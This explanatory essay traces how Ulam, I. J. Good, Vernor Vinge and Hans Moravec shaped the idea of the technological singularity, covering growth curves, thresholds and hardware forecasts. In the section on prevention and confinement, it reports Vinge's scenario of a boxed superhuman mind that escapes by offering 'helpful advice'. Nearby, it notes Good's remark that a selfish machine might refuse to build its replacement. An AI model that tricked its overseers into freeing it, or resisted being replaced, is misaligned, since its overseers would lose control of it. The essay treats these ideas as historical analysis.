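# The 1990s advocates of the technological singularity and their effect on how AI progress is described

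## Trends, thresholds and the meaning of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so much that earlier ways of predicting the future fail. Writers differ on how fast the change would come and whether people would survive it. The idea gained a following in the 1990s through a few advocates, including Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer; the Extropians, a largely libertarian movement of technology optimists with a magazine and a mailing list; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about the subject as a teenager in 1996. They argued that people would probably build such an intelligence within decades, and that doing so would end the ordinary course of history.

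The advocates mostly used curves of computing power to predict when the singularity would happen, and they argued that it would matter because of what would follow once a machine passed a certain level of intelligence. Both ideas were in print by the mid-1960s, so the advocates did not move the discussion of AI from curves to levels. The two ideas are easy to confuse because the word "singularity" has been used for both.

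### Two kinds of claim

A trend claim is a prediction that some measured quantity will keep following a known curve. For example, someone who finds that the water in a bath is rising one centimetre a minute might predict that it will keep rising at that rate. A threshold claim is a prediction that once a certain level is reached, what happens next will follow different rules, whatever the curve looked like before. In the bath example, this could be the prediction that the water will spill onto the floor when it reaches the rim.

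Together, the two claims imply a flood in twenty minutes, but either can be wrong without the other. If somebody turns down the tap, the flood still comes, but later. If the bath has an overflow pipe, the floor stays dry even though the ruler measurements were correct. Measuring the rising water, however exactly, will not show whether there is an overflow pipe. Data from below a threshold can help to date the crossing, but predicting what happens beyond it requires an argument about the mechanism.

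The most important trend in this history is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described a doubling every year in 1965 and revised it to every two years in 1975. At that rate, the number grows about a thousandfold in twenty years. Moore's law is a law only in the sense that the industry kept achieving this growth. It counts components, not speed or calculations per dollar, though people often use the name loosely for the growth of computing power in general. Predicting a thinking machine from Moore's law requires further claims about how much computing power such a machine needs and who will write the software, because the law doesn't concern intelligence.

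### Growth with and without a special date

Moore's law describes exponential growth, in which a quantity *x* grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

dx/dt = kx, which gives x(t) = x₀e^(kt)

Here x₀ is the starting value and *k* is a constant. The quantity always doubles every (ln 2)/k years, so an exponential curve has no special date at which it takes off. People often speak of a "knee" where the curve turns from flat to steep, but its position depends on the scale of the axis and moves when the graph is redrawn with a different scale.

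Now let the rate grow with the square of the quantity:

dx/dt = kx², which gives x(t) = x₀/(1 − kx₀t)

The easiest way to see what happens is to follow 1/x, which under this law falls in a straight line, losing *k* every year. It starts at 1/x₀, so it hits zero at the time t = 1/(k·x₀), and at that moment *x* itself is infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a pattern that Yudkowsky would later use for a forecast. With x₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, the two laws start out at the same pace and then part company:

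| Year | Growth at rate kx | Growth at rate kx² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a formula with a singularity, where its value goes to infinity at a particular date, must stop applying before that date. In a well-known example from 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a growth law to twenty-four estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Brad Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best fit was very close to growth at rate kx², and that it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The team had a reason to expect such a law. Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a jar because they compete, but people cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster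 per head.

Von Foerster's curve did well for three decades. Population began to fall behind it around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The formula predicted more than 26 billion people by the start of 2020, but the world in late 2026 has about 8.3 billion. The biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), dates the all-time peak in population growth to the early 1960s, just after the paper came out, so von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The extrapolation failed before its target date even though it had two thousand years of data and a plausible mechanism behind it.

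Von Foerster's curve has a singularity but no threshold, since it follows one growth law from the first century to the date of the singularity. A curve can also have a threshold but no singularity. For example, a quantity could grow exponentially with k = 0.03 a year until it reaches some level, and with k = 0.3 from then on. Its doubling time would drop from about 23 years to 2.3, and anyone who had extended the old curve would soon be badly wrong, even though the quantity never becomes infinite. A threshold claim requires only that the growth law change once some level is passed. Such a claim can therefore still be true if computing power grows "only" exponentially, and an upward bend in some curve is not enough to establish it.

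### What the level is

Anyone who claims that AI will cross a threshold has to say what level they mean. The older literature usually calls that level "strong AI", a term with two meanings. The philosopher John Searle introduced it in 1980 for the view, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rule book. Searle argued that even if the answers were perfect, the person would understand nothing, so running the right program cannot be enough for understanding. Engineers and futurists came to use the term for a machine with general intelligence at the human level, whether or not it is conscious. Below, "strong AI" has this second meaning unless otherwise noted.

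The threshold claim is about what a machine can do. Searle's argument sets no limit on that, even if it succeeds, because his room gives good answers by hypothesis. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reply in the same way to objections from consciousness in general, which they say are not objections to machines outperforming humans. A machine that could do the work of a chip designer would still design chips, even if it understood nothing in Searle's sense.

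Human-level ability is one possible threshold. Some writers instead place the change at superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Others place it at the skill a machine needs to improve its own design, which might come earlier.

### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

The word "singularity" entered this discussion through Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) *John von Neumann*, an obituary written for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann, a friend and mathematician who had worked on the design of early computers, about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. This progress, he writes, gives the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

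Ulam's mention of the singularity is a single sentence. Later writers often treat it as a quotation from von Neumann, but it is Ulam's summary of a conversation between the two men, and it does not record which of them brought up the singularity. In a letter of 30 December, Ulam told Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, that he had written the draft in haste to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1957). The exact wording therefore should not be given much weight.

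The passage does not mention machines smarter than people, even though von Neumann spent his last years on a theory of automata, which Ulam describes elsewhere in the same obituary. In the sentence just before, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that people might one day lose interest in abstract research and turn to entirely different things. In Ulam's account, technology as a whole and changes in the way people live are accelerating, and no particular invention sets off the break. Ulam is describing a trend and suggests that it cannot go on for ever.

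Both men would have known the technical meaning of "essential singularity", which does not quite fit the kx² formula. The blow-up there is a pole, a milder kind of singularity near which the function grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function comes as close as one likes to every value. Perhaps Ulam chose the stronger term to suggest that nobody could say what lay on the other side, or perhaps he only liked the sound of it. A page later he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation". Mathematicians use this procedure to extend a function beyond the region where they know it, but they cannot carry it through a singular point. By Ulam's account, von Neumann foresaw much of the Second World War correctly, but then expected another calamity almost at once, which did not come.

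### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The threshold argument came from a different author, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the war. Turing had already made a bare version of the claim in 1951, when he remarked that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good supplied a mechanism in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He supposed that somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Its owners could then have it design a better one, and at that point an "explosion" would occur.

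He also gave a reason to expect little warning. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many. For this reason he favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which might lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The premise about usefulness has held up poorly, since programs far below human generality have been useful for decades. Good himself soon qualified it, allowing in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that machines might stall at a modest level and still be "fantastically useful" for finding information.

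The version that everyone quotes appeared three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs the argument in a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
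4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault if people can build the first such machine and better designers make better machines. The fourth is weaker than "unquestionably" suggests. Suppose the second machine beats the first by 10 points on some scale, the third beats the second by 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but the total gain never reaches 20. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier by more than the work gets harder, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee that. Good knew there might be a ceiling, but in the 1962 essay he called it "odds on" that none exists. He also considered whether very large brains might become too hard to organise, but preferred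 to explain the limits of human brains by the size of neurons and the weight of the head, which need not limit a machine. This explanation gives his view some support but falls well short of proving it.

Good also addressed another gap in his argument, which was that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He answered that it could improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

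A note to Good's 1962 essay defines "explosive" as far faster than anything that has happened before in any science. This definition doesn't require an infinite quantity, a finite date or a curve of any kind. Good treated the dates he offered as guesses. In the IBM lecture he suggested about twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he suggested 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not within the twentieth century. All three predictions failed. He misjudged the pace of progress, but the missed dates leave open whether an explosion will occur.

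In his most famous line, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is strange because it relies on the machine to explain how to control it. James Barrat notes, in an extract from his book on AI risk published as Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that people who quote the passage usually cut this clause. The collection of Good's sayings at organism.earth also omits it, ending the sentence with a full stop before "provided". Without the condition, the line reads as a plain promise. Good was an enthusiast, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, but he had seen the danger from the start. In the IBM lecture he had already given Utopia and the extermination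 of the human race as the two possible outcomes, and said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

In his obituary, Ulam used the word "singularity" to write about acceleration and did not mention intelligent machines. Good's computing paper described a machine that passes a certain level of intelligence, but did not call this a singularity. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quoted the two passages one after the other, and Ulam's word has since become the name for the mechanism Good described. When the philosopher David Chalmers analysed Good's argument in *The Singularity*, he reported that people now often called the intelligence explosion itself "the singularity".

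## Vernor Vinge's argument, 1983 to 1993

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote "hard" science fiction, in which the author tries to work out realistically what technology will do. He came to the singularity through a problem with his own stories. In "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* magazine printed in 1966, experimenters connect a chimpanzee's brain to a computer. Vinge never wrote the obvious sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

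Vinge told this story in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that *Vinge law* quotes at length. He had extended existing technology in a straightforward way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", because he could not say what a mind much better than his own would think of. Mark Twain could have predicted television, he wrote, but that kind of extrapolation is forever beyond a dog. Twain lacked only information about later inventions, which a dog could not understand even if someone explained it. Vinge thought writers trying to describe superhuman minds were in the dog's position.

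Vinge told Blaschke in *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, that he first used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. It first appeared in print in a piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular science magazine. In the key passage, which is the first quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then have reached "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

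This passage contains no curve and gives no date except "soon". Other science-fiction writers had already drawn curves. Broderick (2012) describes a 1952 essay in which Robert Heinlein plotted "the curve of human achievement" up to 1950 and sketched four ways it might continue to 2000. Heinlein was asking which continuation was right, whereas Vinge named an event after which he believed no continuation would be useful. Readers sometimes confused the two ideas. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, a character credits the singularity to Vinge but explains it as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up, without mentioning minds smarter than ours.

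### Four routes and a date

Vinge set out the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he wrote for a NASA symposium in March 1993. He expected technology to create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he compared the resulting change to the rise of human life on Earth. He saw four ways in which it might happen:

1. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
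2. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but by his own account all four depend on computer hardware, so a stall in computing would delay them all. He wrote that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in notes from 2003, printed with the essay in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he added that the biological route depends on it indirectly. The number of routes would be a strong reason if they were independent, since four independent routes that each had an even chance of failing would all fail only one time in sixteen.

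Vinge also based his date on hardware progress, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. "Based largely on this trend", he expected superhuman intelligence within the next thirty years. The shorter magazine version, Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, omits "largely", which makes the forecast sound more like a simple extrapolation than it was.

People usually quote the forecast from the abstract, where Vinge writes that "within thirty years" we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly after. He is more careful in the body of the essay, where he writes that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gives dates because a deadline of "thirty years from now" can be postponed indefinitely, and the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been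 making claims like this for thirty years.

The thirty-year forecast in the abstract differs from the range. Thirty years from March 1993 ended in 2023, and the abstract sets no earliest date. The range runs until 2030, so it is still open in 2026, and an arrival in 1999, for example, would have counted as a miss. The abstract is about having the means, while the range is for the event itself, and "I'll be surprised" is weaker than "will". In the 2003 notes Vinge still thought the range reasonable. In an interview for *Wired* magazine, Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, he allowed fifty years either for the singularity to happen or for people to learn in detail why it can't.

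Predicting a date from the hardware curve required an estimate of how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed widely about that. Vinge reports that at a workshop held by the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware parity, the date at which a computer performs as many operations per second as a brain, was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of parity. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every two years, it makes up a factor of a thousand in about 20 years, by 2012, and a factor of ten billion in about 66 years, by 2058, so the disagreement about neurons could move the date by almost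 half a century even if the curve held perfectly.

Ten to forty years from 1992 is 2002 to 2032, nearly the same as Vinge's range. But Vinge thought the software would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He did not estimate how long after parity this would happen. If parity had come at the late end of the estimate, any delay would have pushed the event past 2030, so his range is narrower than his evidence justifies.

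### What follows from smarter minds

Vinge's argument relies on the hardware curve only until the first superhuman mind exists. After that, he reasons, greater-than-human intelligence will drive progress much faster, and he sees no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. This is I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge remarks that von Neumann seems to have had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he argues, there would only be a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

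His main support is an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each change on real animals. Humans can test possibilities in their heads and reject the bad ones, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that a mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

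Vinge's argument depends on a step from machines that equal humans to machines that surpass them, but in the essay he says only that there is "little doubt" that the second would come shortly after the first. According to the transcript in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), he had to defend this step at the symposium when the physicist and science-fiction writer Geoffrey Landis, who chaired the closing panel, asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that the word "design" might have to be weakened. He said programmers of the largest systems were already letting tools produce partial solutions, keeping those that worked and doing more of the same, without understanding every step. He added that parents don't understand the children they create either.

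Evolution made human minds without understanding anything, so this answers the objection that nobody can make a mind better than his own. But it doesn't show that the step would be short. Such a search needs a test for telling a better mind from a worse one. When somebody in the audience asked how people would recognise a higher intelligence, Moravec answered that it would beat them, in business for instance. That test is usable but could be slow, because a company may take years to fail.

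Vinge was also unsure how fast the transition would be. In the essay he says the old rules might disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wonders what the world might look like a month or two, or a day or two, afterwards. In the 2003 notes he distinguishes a "hard takeoff", which would take a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which would take decades or perhaps more than a century. The analogy with humans fits both, because humans changed the world very quickly by the standards of evolution but still took many thousands of years.

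Vinge concludes that the singularity is a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". His reason is the argument about Twain and the dog, that a lesser mind cannot foresee what a greater one will do. Faster progress alone would not be enough, because people can often predict a fast process quite well. Moravec had objected to Vinge's conclusion as early as 1982. Vinge recalled in Orban (2024), *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, an interview recorded in 2008, that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec told him that the change would be smooth and intelligible to somebody who took part, and that he intended "to ride that curve" himself. Vinge conceded that his claim might turn out to be moot if people became smarter along the way.

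The claim is also too strong for those who stay behind. A chess player cannot predict the moves of a program that plays better than she does, since otherwise she could play equally well by making those moves herself, but she can predict that she will lose. *Vinge law* draws the same distinction between a smarter agent's exact actions, which are unpredictable, and its success in achieving its goals, which one may be able to predict. Some models of the future would therefore remain usable if somebody knew those goals. Later in the essay, Vinge himself predicts that the minds of the new era will communicate at far higher rates than speech allows, and will copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the idea of a separate self would lose much of its meaning.

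### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguishes two ways of being more intelligent than a human. A mind with "weak superhumanity" thinks like a human but much faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he admits that it is hard to say precisely what. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce even one human insight in a thousand years of a dog's life. He evidently thinks not, although he allows that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

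The panel argued about the same question without using Vinge's terms. Landis asked why programs that became faster should also count as smarter. In NASA's transcript, Moravec replied that speed and memory are enough, because people with enough paper and sharp pencils can handle almost arbitrarily big problems and run out only of time. Landis objected that relativity would have been an impressive achievement even if it had taken Einstein fifty years. Moravec's answer works for any problem that a person could eventually finish. No amount of time would help Vinge's dog, and it is an open question whether humans are ever in that position. Extra time might help a human mind much more than a dog's, because people, unlike dogs, can write down their steps, check them and build on other people's results.

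Faster progress requires only weak superhumanity. A researcher who thought a million times faster than normal would get through thirty years of thinking in about sixteen minutes, although her experiments would take as long as ever unless she could simulate them. People would be surprised by how soon she had an idea, but they could understand it once she explained it. The unpredictability that Vinge had encountered as a novelist arises only with strong superhumanity, and he says that the best guesses about the world after the singularity come from thinking about the strong kind.

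Faster chips by themselves only make minds faster. If Vinge is right about the dog, extending the hardware curve will not lead from weak to strong superhumanity unless someone also finds a better design. Vinge could reply that fast minds of human quality would find one quickly. This is plausible, but it assumes that the design problem is easy enough for them to solve quickly, and a graph of computing speed doesn't measure that difficulty.

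### Prevention and confinement

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", Vinge writes. He argues that every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, so a government that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. When the NASA scientist Carol Stoker asked the panel whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business, Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, gave much the same answer, saying that people were competing to get to the place where she did not want to go.

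Competition explains why people would keep improving machines they can control, but it explains less well why anyone would take the last step. Vinge also argues that nobody could control the result, and a weapon or product that escapes its owner gives him no advantage. If anything explains it, it is that people wouldn't know which step was the last. Vinge thought the precipitating event would probably surprise even the researchers, whom he imagines protesting that all their previous models were catatonic and that they were "just tweaking some parameters". So his argument is fairly strong if nobody can see the threshold coming. But people who could see it would have a shared interest in stopping short of it, and Vinge gives no reason why they could never act on that interest.

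Vinge argues against confinement in reply to Eric Drexler, who had proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book on nanotechnology, that people could keep superhuman devices under rules or physical restraints and examine their output safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of subjective time, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. This prisoner is only weakly superhuman, so a strongly superhuman one should find it easier to escape. The example assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and that the masters act on advice they cannot fully check. Masters who asked only for things they could verify would be safer, but they would get less use out of the prisoner.

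Vinge makes a similar point about building rules into the mind itself, like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would make the device clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous version. The strength of this argument depends on how much the rules would reduce the device's ability, which Vinge does not estimate.

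Vinge thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, but he found others more frightening. Minds of human ability might still be used as components of larger systems. Some might do nothing but signal processing, and others might be so single-minded that people today would put them in a mental hospital. These minds might be the nearest things left to human beings. He compared the change to an avalanche that people start and cannot stop, though they may be able to influence where it goes.

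### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge thought there might be an easier way to reach the singularity than AI, which he called Intelligence Amplification, or IA. It covers anything that helps people think, from better interfaces and networks to direct connections with the brain. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in human beings, so building on human minds should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then making one from nothing. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

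He proposed a number of projects:

- Tournaments could admit chess teams made up of a human and a computer.
- Engineers could develop interfaces that work away from a desk, and decision tools in which the user guides the program as well as the other way round.
- Medical researchers could connect nerves to silicon. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise depend on menus.
- In the longer run, animal embryos could grow up with electronic connections in place, since wiring a high-bandwidth link into a finished brain looked almost impossible.

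Vinge thought the fastest-moving project was the internet, as a combination of people and machines. He wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He saw an early sign of this in Usenet, the internet's discussion groups, and thought the computer systems of the day would break under their own complexity without its "group mind" to help their administrators.

Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer than AI, but he did not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made people see competition as deadly. He wrote that a mind built from scratch might therefore be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He claimed only that the IA proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options.

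IA also makes the threshold harder to locate, because a person whose tools improve every year crosses no obvious line, whereas a computer waking up would be a definite event. If Vinge was right that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on the available tests, some users had already reached that level by 1993 without any runaway. Top marks therefore cannot be the threshold he had in mind, and he doesn't say how to recognise the real one.

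### Signs of arrival and of failure

Vinge listed several symptoms of the approaching singularity. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite and eventually causing true technological unemployment. Ideas would spread faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. When he started writing, new ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture. He now put the lead time at about eighteen months, though he admitted that this might just be his imagination failing with age. Other artists would face the same problem as science-fiction writers. He had already heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

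These symptoms are weak evidence for a threshold, because all of them would also appear if automation and communication improved gradually for a century and no machine ever became smarter than its makers. Their absence would be stronger evidence against Vinge's argument than their presence is for it, though he allowed for delay. He expected the critics of machine intelligence to "have good press" until computers matched the brain.

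Vinge wrote that there might never be a singularity if neurons were far more powerful than most people thought, or if John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right that machines cannot have minds. In that case, he expected to see hardware curves begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up. This would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

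By 2003 Vinge thought that this account had missed the strongest argument against him, which was software. Perhaps engineers would get all the computing power they wanted and never learn to organise it into a mind. He put this half-jokingly as a counterpart to Moore's law: the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. As a formula, with *S* for software, *H* for hardware and *c* for a constant:

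S = c · log H

Under this law, every thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount to what software can do. If one such improvement raises *S* from 10 to 13, the next two raise it to 16 and then 19. Software therefore improves only linearly while hardware grows exponentially. Software would still eventually reach any given level, but faster computers would not cause runaway growth.

### Whether the consequences follow from the curve

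Under Vinge's counterpart to Moore's law, his trend claim could hold indefinitely and his threshold claim could still be false, so the consequences don't follow from the trend alone. They also require that somebody will write the software, that a machine equal to humans will quickly lead to a better one, and that better minds will speed progress up more than the remaining problems slow it down. Vinge gives reasons for each of these assumptions, mostly analogies, but none is a measurement of computing power.

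Vinge could also be wrong about the date and right about the consequences. In the interview with Kelly, he called his vision "very narrow" and stated it without relying on a growth curve. He argued that if people ever succeed in making machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to machines that are smarter, and that is the end of the human era. Because this claim is conditional, missing his deadline would not refute it, but steady hardware progress also lends it little support. In Vinge (2005), *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he needs exponential growth to continue only long enough to create "our post-human successors", whatever the trend does afterward.

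Vinge expected the hardware curve to flatten unless engineers could automate more and more of the design work, so a curve that kept rising would be some evidence that machines were taking over the design of machines. This evidence would be rather indirect, since a chip company can also keep the curve rising by hiring more engineers and building more expensive factories.

### Where the essay appeared and who read it

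The symposium, Vision-21, took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it to bring together people with speculative ideas about the far future, and its subtitle referred to "the Era of Cyberspace". Vinge was one of four keynote speakers, with Moravec, Stoker and Krueger. The attendee list in the proceedings has about 75 names, most of them from the Lewis centre and its contractors, so the essay's first audience was largely aerospace engineers. The notes on his workshop cover computer tools for sculptors and public access to the internet, but don't mention the end of the human era.

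To reach participants further afield, the call for papers, Chen (1992), *Vision 21 Symposium Announcement and Call for Papers*, went out on the Usenet group for virtual reality on 31 December 1992. NASA published the proceedings in December 1993, with Vinge's essay as the first featured paper. US depository libraries, which hold government publications for the public, received the proceedings on microfiche. The magazine version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, which reached readers outside engineering. Vinge also let anyone copy the whole essay if they kept his notice, which made it easy to share online. In 1995, *Wired* brought the bare version of the argument to general technology readers.

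Science-fiction readers encountered the idea ten years before other readers did. *Locus*, the field's trade magazine, calls the 1993 paper hugely influential among science-fiction writers, many of whom based stories on it. By the spring of 1994 the idea was familiar enough that an anonymous contributor to the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* joked about an illness whose victims talk excitedly about the singularity and dismiss genetic engineering as obsolete.

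## Computing curves and predicted dates for human-level machines

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 leaned on other people's estimates of hardware parity, and those came from a short calculation. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second a brain performs, looks up how many a computer performs, and counts the doublings needed to close the gap. If *B* is the figure for the brain, *C* the figure for the computer and *d* the number of years in which computers double their power, the wait in years is

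d × log₂(B/C)

Because the predicted date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, large errors in that estimate move the date fairly little. Estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand are only about ten doublings apart, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That is 10 years if computing power doubles every 12 months and 15 years if it doubles every 18. A difference of ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, or about 50 years at 18 months each. The doubling time *d* can matter just as much, since it multiplies the number of doublings. The choice of computer can also matter as much, because a laboratory with ten million dollars reaches any given level of computing power long before a household does.

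### Moravec and the retina

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Hans Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s he was programming a computer to see in stereo and found the laboratory's machine far too slow even for that. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec decided that it needed more computing power, and tried to calculate how much.

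In *Mind Children* (1988) he started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists know what it computes and robot-vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a revised version:

1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
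3. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or 10⁹, instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10¹⁴.

In 1988 Moravec had used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³. In *The Universal Robot*, he equated this to the power of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later scaled by volume instead because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

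Moravec compared what a piece of nerve tissue accomplishes with what a program needs to accomplish the same thing, so he didn't have to know how neurons work. When one reader objected that structures inside each neuron might also compute, he could answer that the retina's performance already included whatever they contributed. But he was extrapolating from the retina alone. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is flat and highly optimised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg roughly estimated that 10¹⁶ signals a second pass between small columns of neurons in the cortex. This estimate is a hundred times Moravec's figure and would delay parity with the brain by seven to ten years. Moravec agreed that the retina might be either more or less efficient than average tissue, and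 said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computational equivalent for one.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers need about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's speed at chess was equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction. If Sandberg's estimate for the brain was right, the match would imply a fraction of about one in three thousand, which seems no less plausible, since the brain evolved to do other things.

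To estimate the date, Moravec plotted how much computing $1,000 had bought since 1900. After the Second World War the amount doubled every two years, but by the 1980s it was doubling every 18 months, and by the late 1990s about every 12. Sandberg tried to fit the data to a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but found only that growth was faster than exponential. In 1998 a typical AI program had about 500 million instructions per second available. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take between 17 and 18 doublings, or until about 2016 if each took 12 months and 2024 if each took 18. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach parity in the 2020s, and home computers before 2030.

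The biggest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the human brain's computing power, but Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people cost so much less. Another commenter, David Villa, objected that if $20 million could bring a machine close to human intelligence, thirty or forty million might take it beyond, after which it could improve itself. Moravec replied that too few people believed in that outcome to fund it, and that he would rather work patiently towards AI around 2020 than campaign for a crash project.

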